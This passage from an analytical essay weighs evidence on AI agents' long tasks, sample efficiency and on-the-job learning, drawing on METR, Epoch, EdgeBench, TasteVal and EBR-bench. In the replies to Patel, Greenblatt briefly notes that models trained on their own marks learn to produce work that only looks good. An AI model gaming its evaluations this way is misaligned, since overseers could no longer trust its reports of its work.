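METR's measure ignores the time the AI takes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent can do half of everything a person does in two hours, because, as Ord noted, the original tasks all had automatic scoring and involved no work with other agents.

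GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes. That paper found that the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports a doubling time of four months for the version of the plot before its latest update.

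The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) revised the task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, and that a consistent error in human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

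Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not add the same amount of difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for models, so difficulty rose far less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought it probably could not reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. In September METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

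On 20 November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. The models had to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

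*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This shows how badly a horizon from automatically scored tasks can predict performance on a company's own work. It does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, because the extrapolations are not METR's own measurements.

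### Projects that last for days

MirrorCode, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, tests AI agents on far longer projects than most benchmarks do. An agent must rebuild one of 25 real programs, such as an interpreter or a bioinformatics tool, without access to the source code or human help. Epoch estimates that a human engineer without AI would need weeks or months for the hardest ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the programs, the most of any model tested. One run of a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

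If a program takes thousands of steps, an agent that makes an unrepaired error in 1% of them would score far below 56%. Agents on MirrorCode can compare their program's output with the original's, so they can find and repair errors as they go. A reader of the newsletter objected that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions, which an agent can build one at a time and may have seen in training. This is a good reason not to generalise to projects that need an original design. It also suggests that an AI can manage a long project more easily when it divides into parts that can each be checked.

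*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 coding agents on 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The agents had to extend their own code repeatedly, so early design decisions affected later work. No agent completed a problem from start to finish, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. The agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 human-written projects, and its structure had eroded twice as much. Human projects also deteriorated over time, but less often and by smaller amounts.

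Messy code left over from earlier checkpoints cannot explain all of the failures. The best agent passed about 29 checkpoints across 36 problems, so it must have failed the first checkpoint of at least seven problems, before it had written any earlier code. The results date from March 2026, and later models may do better. A benchmark that only tests whether the code runs would still not detect the growing mess, because agents sometimes passed a checkpoint with code that would make the next change harder.

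Results from games suggest that length alone no longer stops the best models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models that had struggled to win the strategy game Slay the Spire six months earlier now won more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, playing for long stretches without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games at that difficulty. Harder decisions lowered its win rate far more than the length of the game did, since it won only 17% at the hardest difficulty, compared with about 85% for top human players.

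### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch also tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In October, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

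Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The leading commercial models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments or interpreting results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, and again none met the standard for an employee.

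These tests are small and apply one employer's standard. But the staff who do this work can recognise a weak report that would pass an automatic check, and the tasks were not written to suit AI. Together with METR's results, the tests suggest a weakness in judgment that shows up in long projects because they require more judgment.

### Which failures a better harness would fix

| Reported failure | What a harness could do | Likely verdict |
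|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips on steps that a program can check | Test each part and redo the ones that fail | Removable, at extra cost |
| More errors after earlier errors | Remove the wrong answers from view, or turn on reasoning | Removable |
| Code that gets messier with each change | Add a review and a clean-up after every change | Undecided |
| Misread instructions | Have the model ask questions before it starts | Partly removable |
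| Poor choice of experiments, measures or conclusions | Little, because no program can check the choice | Missing at this budget |

A harness can make a large difference to the first two failures without containing any information about the answer. Messy code is harder to classify as a removable handicap or a missing capability. A harness can prompt the agent to clean up its code, but the agent still has to recognise a good design, and its failures at the first checkpoints suggest that the mess was not its only difficulty.

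The original METR paper found that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. Better memory would help an agent keep track of what it had found, but not choose which experiment was worth running. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it works best where a program can score the result, and it may take months to learn whether a research question was good.

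A judge can test whether a model fails at a long project because of the project's length or because of poor judgment by testing the hard step on its own. The judge gives the model accurate notes on everything that came before and asks it only to choose the next experiment. If the model chooses well, a better harness should help with the whole project. If it still chooses badly, length was not the problem, and the next thing to try is a small amount of training on good choices.

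Epoch allows each model one attempt without help, whereas a new employee would normally get comments on a first draft. An easy experiment would be for the judge to give each model one round of comments and see whether its second draft meets the standard. A weaker model should get the same comments, as a control. If only the stronger model passes after a general remark, such as that the conclusion goes beyond the data, it had more of the ability than its first draft showed.

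## Needing far more examples than people do

Sceptics often say that AI models need thousands or even millions of times as much data as people do. Their figures come from three separate comparisons: how much text developers use in pretraining, how many attempts a model makes at each practice problem during reinforcement learning, and how many examples a finished model needs when a user gives it an unfamiliar task. A poor result on one does not imply a poor result on another, since a model pretrained on trillions of words may still learn a card game from one page of rules.

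### Three comparisons with people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models pretrain on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though on his figures it ranges from 50,000-fold at ten trillion tokens to a millionfold at 200 trillion. Counting sights and sounds as tokens would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions and cut the ratio to very roughly a thousand. Patel doesn't think this correction explains much, because people who are blind or deaf miss much of that input and have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

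Patel compares a student, who might work through a textbook problem once or twice, with a model in reinforcement learning, which makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. Each attempt can also teach the model very little. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and only when the two are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* applies this to tasks so long that one attempt takes over a million tokens, and estimates that reinforcement learning now yields about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. This estimate doesn't measure how useful the information is, and a bit about which of its own methods works may help a model more than a bit of web text.

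Few examples can still mean many attempts. Wang and colleagues' model made about two million at its single geometry problem.

The usual comparison for learning new tasks is driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience as training. Part of the difference may come from hardware, because the network that steers a car has to fit on a computer inside it, and smaller networks need more data to reach the same performance.

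Large language models often learn much faster than that. Gemini learned to translate Kalamang from two books, and the best models now finish most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the typical successful person. Of the three comparisons, this one is the most informative about what a finished model can do, and its results vary the most from task to task.

### A human lifetime and a training run

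Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password-lock experiments, compares people and models by computation instead of data. He estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and in 2025 he expected AI companies to start training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. One such run would use more computation than 3,000 human lifetimes.

The lifetime figure depends on how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows. According to an Open Philanthropy report, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and the chance that more than 10²¹ would be necessary is below 10%. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the lower rate gives 10²⁴ operations, about three times Greenblatt's figure. The higher rate gives 10³⁰, a thousand times as many as the training run used.

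Greenblatt considers an AI that learns as much from each example as the most capable people do, without using more computation than a brain. A single training run could give it thousands of lifetimes of learning, and it would almost immediately be far beyond any human. He concludes that as long as AI is not vastly superhuman, it must either learn less from each example than people do or need more computation per example to match them.

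Greenblatt also thinks that AI will probably fully automate AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. Developers can make up for inefficient learning by building many practice environments, using a great deal of computation where feedback is scarce, and teaching a skill once and then running as many copies as they like. If he is right, a forecaster shouldn't treat human-level sample efficiency as a prerequisite for the most important changes. Someone who expects slow progress because of the gap in sample efficiency has to explain why these workarounds will fail.

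### Whether the gap is fundamental

Much of the sceptics' case rests on a definition from François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. He chose this definition because a developer with unlimited data can train a system to almost any level of skill. A high score on a familiar kind of test may therefore reflect how much practice the system had.

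But people also start with a great deal of knowledge, which a fair comparison has to take into account. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simple platform game. People normally finished it in under two minutes, but they took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the visual cues that identify objects, ladders and enemies. Much of what looks like fast learning in a new game is knowledge that players already had. Chollet's definition accounts for this knowledge, but raw comparisons based on figures such as a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice don't.

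Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first, but even more extreme. This would explain how a model can do very well on tests and then make basic mistakes at work.

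The standard reply is that evolution pretrained humans, in effect, so it is fairer to compare people with pretrained models. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, has called pretraining a "crappy evolution". Sutskever partly accepted this for sight and movement, but pointed out that reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

Patel objects that the genome is too small for evolution to have passed on a trained network the size of a leading model. The genome holds about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution may instead have passed on good learning rules and a sense of what is worth paying attention to, in which case the brain would have a better way of learning than current models do.

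His other objection is harder to answer, because it concerns models that have already been through pretraining. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. That doesn't show how much a model needs, because companies want high scores across millions of users' requests and the cost per user is tiny. Cai and colleagues' cycle of training on 20 worked solutions suggests that far fewer examples can bring out a lot of ability. Measuring the need would require plotting performance against number of examples for people and models learning the same skill.

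A different reply blames the gap on size. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and Patel guesses that leading models have about five trillion weights. Larger networks learn more from the same data, so scaling up might close the gap. Patel tests this with the formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. It describes a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

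Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor that no model's loss can get below, and A and B are constants. The study estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If developers split their computation optimally between size and data, the data term makes up α/(α + β), or about 55%, of the loss above the floor. An infinitely large network would remove the other 45%. It could then match the original model's loss with a data term about 1.82 times as large, which would reduce the tokens needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or between eight and nine.

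Patel rounds this to ten. By this formula, no increase in model size can close a gap of thousands, let alone a million, so Patel infers that people are on a different curve. But the formula describes one way of training, and developers have had little reason to look for ways that need less data while new text was easy to get.

Karpathy's complaint is about reinforcement learning, which he described to Patel in October 2025 as "sucking supervision through a straw". The model receives a single score after a long attempt, and training applies that score to every step, including wrong turns in an attempt that happened to end well. A person would review the work to see which parts had helped. He also suspected that models memorise too easily, whereas people's poor memories force them to look for general patterns.

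Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks models learn from the wrong material as well as by the wrong method. He wants agents to learn from their own experience instead of from what people have written. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world.

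The reply to both is mainly economic. A person who had to read all the public code on the internet to become a programmer would be unemployable, as Patel says, but a company can spread the cost of teaching one model over billions of uses. Wasteful training therefore doesn't stop models from learning common tasks that a developer can prepare them for, but it is an obstacle for work that changes from day to day in ways nobody can practise beforehand. Patel counts even software engineering as such work.

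In November, Patel (2026) still named fast mastery of unfamiliar video games as a key difference between people and current AI (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI research has many results that a program can check, and models improve quickly at such work. Someone can therefore accept nearly all of the sceptics' account of how models learn and still reject their forecast of slow progress.

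### How agents improve over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) provides the best measurements of learning by finished models. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company that owns TikTok, built a benchmark of 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Experts took an average of 57 hours per task, on the tasks for which the group has records. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can test its work freely in its own workspace and submit versions to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments. The model's weights stay fixed, so anything the agent learns during a run is stored only in its context window and files.

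The researchers collected about 38,000 hours of such work. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.) With a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of three hours and β = 1, an agent would score 25 after one hour, 50 after three, 75 after nine and 90 after 27. Each tripling of the time raises the score, but later triplings add fewer points. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models in the main experiment, scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

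ByteDance Seed explains the shape by treating a task as a network of small pieces, where solving one piece helps with its neighbours. If x is the share that the agent has solved, progress depends on both x, which supplies the help, and 1 − x, which is what remains to be done. The assumption is that

dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x),

and solving this equation gives the curve above. It uses the logarithm of time on the theory that each equal step up in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search through. The derivation requires that solved pieces help unsolved ones about equally across the whole network, and the researchers say that it can fail when a task has a strong bottleneck.

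Averaging can hide how individual runs progress. ByteDance Seed ran every task three times with each model, which gave 402 curves per model, and many of them contain long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. For example, if an agent scores nothing on each of 100 tasks until it finds the key idea, then immediately scores 100, and it finds the idea within one hour in 25 tasks, within three hours in 50 and within nine hours in 75, the average follows exactly the smooth curve of the example above, even though the agent never improved gradually on any task. Likewise, a ceiling of 50 could mean that the agent half-finishes every task or that it finishes half of them and will never manage the rest, and this difference matters to an employer with one particular project.

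The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the averages, but three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for this curve. The data therefore favour an S-shape in the logarithm of time but don't single out one formula. The curve is still useful for prediction. When the researchers fitted it to the first six and a half hours, its forecasts for the rest of the run were typically within a point of the actual averages.

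S(t) records the best score so far, so it can never fall, and it would rise even for an agent that tried things at random. To find out how much of the rise came from experience, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. One continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, scored 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is the benefit of remembering what happened more than two hours earlier. It understates the total benefit of learning, because each short run could also learn within its two hours.

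In one 12-hour run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave that scientists detected. It submitted 224 versions and raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of the versions improved that score by at least a tenth of a point. The useful attempts came when the agent used the feedback to work out which part of the analysis was wrong and concentrated on that part. Karpathy says reinforcement learning lacks this kind of review, which the agent does within a single run without any change to its weights.

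### Whether models are learning faster

To compare generations of models, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts all scored about 7 points, and defined learning speed as the gain over the next two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the overall trend is a doubling about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were improvements, though these models did not consistently submit more often.

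Two models can do equally well on their first attempts without knowing the same amount. The newer one may know many more things to try second and third, in which case part of the gain is prior knowledge that takes time to apply. The measure also counts hours instead of examples, so a model that merely worked faster would appear to learn faster. *EdgeBench* is strong evidence that finished models learn from feedback, and increasingly quickly. But although it records how long experts took, it has no learning curves for people, so it can't show how far models are behind or ahead of them.

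### A comparison with human researchers

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested people and models under the same conditions. They wanted to measure one part of what researchers call taste, namely how well someone designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model, and they have kept the details secret so that solutions can't leak into training data. The person or model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

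They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to study the relevant research first. The standard for each task was the best expert's attempt. A model's compute multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a score divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model because its typical run had to beat the best human attempt. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with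 every 14 months before that.

The scores that models reach by the end of their 40 hours have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Models are matching an expert's result much sooner, but their lead over it is not growing at the same pace. The strongest human researchers also handled evidence more carefully than the models. They first measured how much a result varies when nothing changes, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress.

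The set-up favours the models in two ways. They have read far more of the research literature than any expert, knowledge that Chollet's definition would discount, and every task supplies a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks this could be chance, and the experts never had to work without the score. But many real research questions have no such score, and an agent that has to invent its own may use many experiments to improve the wrong thing.

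Taste also includes choosing which question to study, which *TasteVal* leaves out. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to measuring this, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and experienced researchers' preferences between them. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time, only 27 points above the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, any model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, not how the proposed experiments turn out.

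On tasks with quick feedback, finished models no longer always need far more examples than people do. Neither benchmark measures how much data and practice went into training the models, so the gaps in pretraining data and practice attempts remain. They matter most when a judge finds that an ability is missing and developers have to teach it. For spreadsheet work, developers can hire hundreds of experts and check millions of attempts. For a skill that few people have, or one whose results take months to appear, there may not be enough experts to write examples or enough results to learn from.

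## Not learning on the job

The agents in *EdgeBench* improved over twelve hours, but unless someone passes on their files, the next agent starts where the first one did. Continual learning would make such gains last. Most people get better at any job they hold for a few months, and stay better. Dwarkesh Patel thinks models cannot work as real employees until they can do the same.

### Patel's case

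In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel offered his own work as evidence. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools that use language models to clean up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him draft essays. These tasks are short and involve only language, so they should suit the models, but he rated the results five out of ten. He conceded that a model may start out better than the average person, but said users have no good way to give it general feedback. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked, while rewording a model's prompt did not produce nearly as much improvement.

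Patel compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the student after him. No child would learn the saxophone like this, however good the notes became, but Patel says users have no other way to teach a model.

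The comparison works best for skills that nobody can put into words. A model that already writes well and only needs to learn one person's taste is more like a trained musician joining a new band, who can learn a good deal from the last player's notes. Patel's experience with essays suggests this. When he rejected a model's paragraph and showed it the one he had written instead, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. The model had learned something about his style from a few examples, but it lost this when the session ended.

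The obvious remedy is compaction, or summarising the earlier work, which coding tools already do. Patel expected these summaries to be unreliable outside software, where less of the work is text. Even when he used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for software, it would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Patel's sequel, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, discussed the practice environments AI companies were paying for to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that if models would soon learn on the job, this training was pointless, and if they would not, AGI was not close. He accepted one reply, that it is cheaper to teach a model to use a browser once than to have each copy learn it separately. But most jobs also require skills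 specific to one company or laboratory.

Patel's example was a biologist he met at a dinner, whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (an immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because it would not be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when a person would pick up both from a colleague's remarks.

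He also rejected the idea that companies are merely slow to adopt new technology, since they hire skilled immigrants who fit in quickly. This is a fair reason to think the models lack something, but it need not be the ability to learn, because companies would also be slow to employ a model that was unreliable or had poor judgment.

Patel expects continual learning to be very valuable once it works, because copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learn, which people can't do. He doesn't expect one company to solve it all at once and gain a runaway lead. He compares it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He also expects diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant probably won't learn much that the others haven't.

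### Replies to Patel

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the June essay in a reply below it on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, but denied that models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. He guesses that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's feedback or their own judgment, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work the same way, he argued, if the rewards came from users' comments and the model's assessment of its own work.

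He thought that models do this worse than people for two reasons, both matters of degree:

- They are worse at judging their own work in a way that holds up under training. A model that trains on its own marks will learn to produce whatever it marks highly, including work that only looks good.
- They learn less from each correction. A new employee may need to hear only once that the boss hates long introductions.

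Later evidence supports the first of these. In the Princeton study of reliability, agents' confidence in their own work barely distinguished their successes from their failures on GAIA. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.0's lead over human researchers disappeared when the score was withheld. But a shortfall of degree can still be large enough to make a model useless in practice. If a model needs a thousand corrections where a person needs one, a manager who will correct it only ten times can't use it.

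Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning, with a little reinforcement learning, would solve the podcasting tasks Patel had described, and that no company had yet turned this into a convenient product. Patel could easily test the first claim by fine-tuning a model on a few hundred transcripts that his editors had corrected, then having someone compare its work with theirs without knowing which was which. If the model did as well, the problem would lie with the products. But a person would have set up the training run, so the result would not show that the model can learn by itself from doing the work.

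His remaining objection was that, for many useful tasks, the inability to learn on the job was not yet what limited models. In 2025, agents could not match what a software engineer could do in three hours because they got confused or worked badly, and practice within a company would not have fixed that. This objection is weaker now that models can finish much longer tasks. As models gain more of a job's general skills, more of their remaining failures will come from not knowing how a particular employer does things.

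Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects continual learning to be less of a barrier than it seems. He could be right if most of what an employee learns in a few months fits into a very long context window, or into notes that the model reads before it starts work. Two tests from 2026, EBR-bench and Continual Learning Bench, measure how well models learn in these ways.

### Where a model can keep its experience

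Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems that learn after release by where they store what they have learned:

- **In the context window.** The model sees its earlier work and the user's reactions to it, and responds accordingly. Everything disappears when the session ends.
- **In an external store.** The system writes notes or files and reads them in later sessions. The weights stay fixed.
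- **In the weights.** Further training changes the model itself, so the experience affects everything it does afterwards.

They describe all of these in terms of the system's state. Given a state z and a question x, the system draws its answer from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question always gets the same distribution of answers. If the system learns, z changes after every exchange, and two copies of one model that work for different customers will develop different states.

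The context window keeps the most detail, but it is limited, and the model has to process all of it again unless someone pays to cache it. Models also tend to work less well when their context gets very long. Notes take up little room, but someone, usually the model, has to decide what to write. GPT-6 Astra is unusually good at this. ARC Prize found that, while playing ARC Prize's puzzle games, Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had made up for the purpose.

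Changing the weights avoids both limits, because the model needs no extra room for what it has learned and doesn't have to look it up. But training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Most products therefore rely on the context window and notes, as do both tests.

### Practising a board game

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models that start out weak at something improve with practice. Between July and October 2026, its results went from no learning at all to a clear improvement in some models, while Epoch changed the test several times. The results would have supported a different conclusion at each stage.

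The game is *Earthborne Rangers*, in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives by playing cards. It is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. The benchmark uses the first five days of the campaign, which take an experienced player two to four hours and offer 21 objectives. The player first builds a deck of 24 cards. Obstacles and hostile animals cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck. A day ends when the deck runs out, so careless play shortens it. Models get the rules, a card database and a map, and they can write notes to themselves. The notes matter because the models' history fills the context window and is compacted several times in a single playthrough.

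In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs in a row, though they knew that only the last six would count. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a player who acts at random. This left the two models with about eight rounds a day instead of fifteen.

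The models also experimented very little. The best deck may score twice as much as the worst, and there are 32 broad types to try, but the agents kept returning to the same few. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter or a fifth as many decks as two older models. Gemini rushed through its last four practice games to get to the ones that counted.

Epoch then gave the models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. They achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives but remained far behind that player. Since they played poorly even with this advice, learning is not their only difficulty.

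In July, it was fair to conclude that these three models did not learn from practice in this harness. Epoch had run each model only one to three times, in a simple harness, and its few trials with code execution and commercial coding agents had made no clear difference. Epoch said there might be a straightforward way to get better play, so a forecaster should have only slightly lowered the odds of a hidden ability.

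**August.** Epoch had already changed the test at the end of July, and Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* records each revision. It began running each model at least ten times, and scored the better of the last two playthroughs. It also began to measure learning gain, which it calls a learning score:

learning gain = score after eight practice playthroughs − score with no practice.

For the second score, Epoch starts a fresh copy of the same model, gives it only two playthroughs, and tells it to do its best right away. Comparing the two scores separates learning from initial skill. A model that scores 9 both with and without practice plays better than one that improves from 4 to 8, but only the second model has learned from practice.

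Around the time of this change, the models' learning gains were negligible or negative. A negative gain means that a model did worse after eight practice games than with none. Epoch attributed this to poor note-taking. A model that writes down a wrong conclusion early may follow it in every later game.

A more detailed guide, which recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to a high score, helped the models more than the first guide had. The models could evidently carry out a better plan than they could work out themselves, so July's poor result with the first guide was partly due to the guide. But a model that plays well by following a detailed guide hasn't shown that it can learn, because the guide contains the lessons it should have learned from practice.

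Epoch also tested two settings for compaction. The harness either summarised a model's history whenever it reached 250,000 tokens, or waited until it filled about 90% of the context window. The table gives the change in score from using the lower setting, where one objective is worth about 4.8 points:

| Model | Score at 250,000 tokens compared with about 90% of the window |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.3 points higher |
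| Claude Opus 5 | 4.3 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.4 points higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 points higher |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.9 points lower |

Changing one setting gained GPT-5.5 nearly three objectives, about as much as the first strategy guide did. Fable 5 lost two and a half objectives at the value that helped GPT-5.5 most, so no one value suited every model. The July tests had used 250,000 tokens, the better setting for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so compaction can't explain why those two failed to learn in July. But compaction would have been a serious problem for anyone who tested Fable 5 the same way and concluded that it lacked the ability.

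Epoch had meanwhile hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to examine the original version. The auditors praised it as a game but concluded that as a test of continual learning it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". The agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors wanted Epoch to warn the agents before each compaction, time compactions to fall between games, allow many more playthroughs and make the agents reorganise their notes regularly.

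Epoch agreed that EBR-bench probably does not measure the most that models can learn, but declined most of the suggestions. It regards keeping good notes and coping with compaction as part of the ability it wants to measure. It tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but dropped the extra ones because they made little difference.

Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Epoch wants to know how well a model would do if a company gave it a notes folder and left it alone. Someone looking for a hidden ability needs to know whether it would help to remind the model to tidy its notes, without telling it anything about the game. As of August, the models did not learn with their own note-taking, and nobody had tested whether a little help with the notes would change this.

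For its human baseline, Epoch recruited 15 people between mid-July and mid-August through its staff's personal and professional networks. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early. The participants used a text interface that gave them the same information as the models. Each had ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted. They could stop sooner by declaring in advance that their next two playthroughs would be the scored ones. The best participant achieved all 21 objectives.

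The human learning gains are not quite comparable with the models'. Epoch couldn't erase people's memories between games, so it subtracted each person's better score in their first two games from their better score in their last two. This may overstate how much people learned, since they knew the first games didn't count and could have used them to explore, but Epoch's review of the game records found that they had tried in earnest from the start. The average is a rough guide to how people in general would do, because it comes from 13 people of varied experience, most of whom the benchmark's makers knew.

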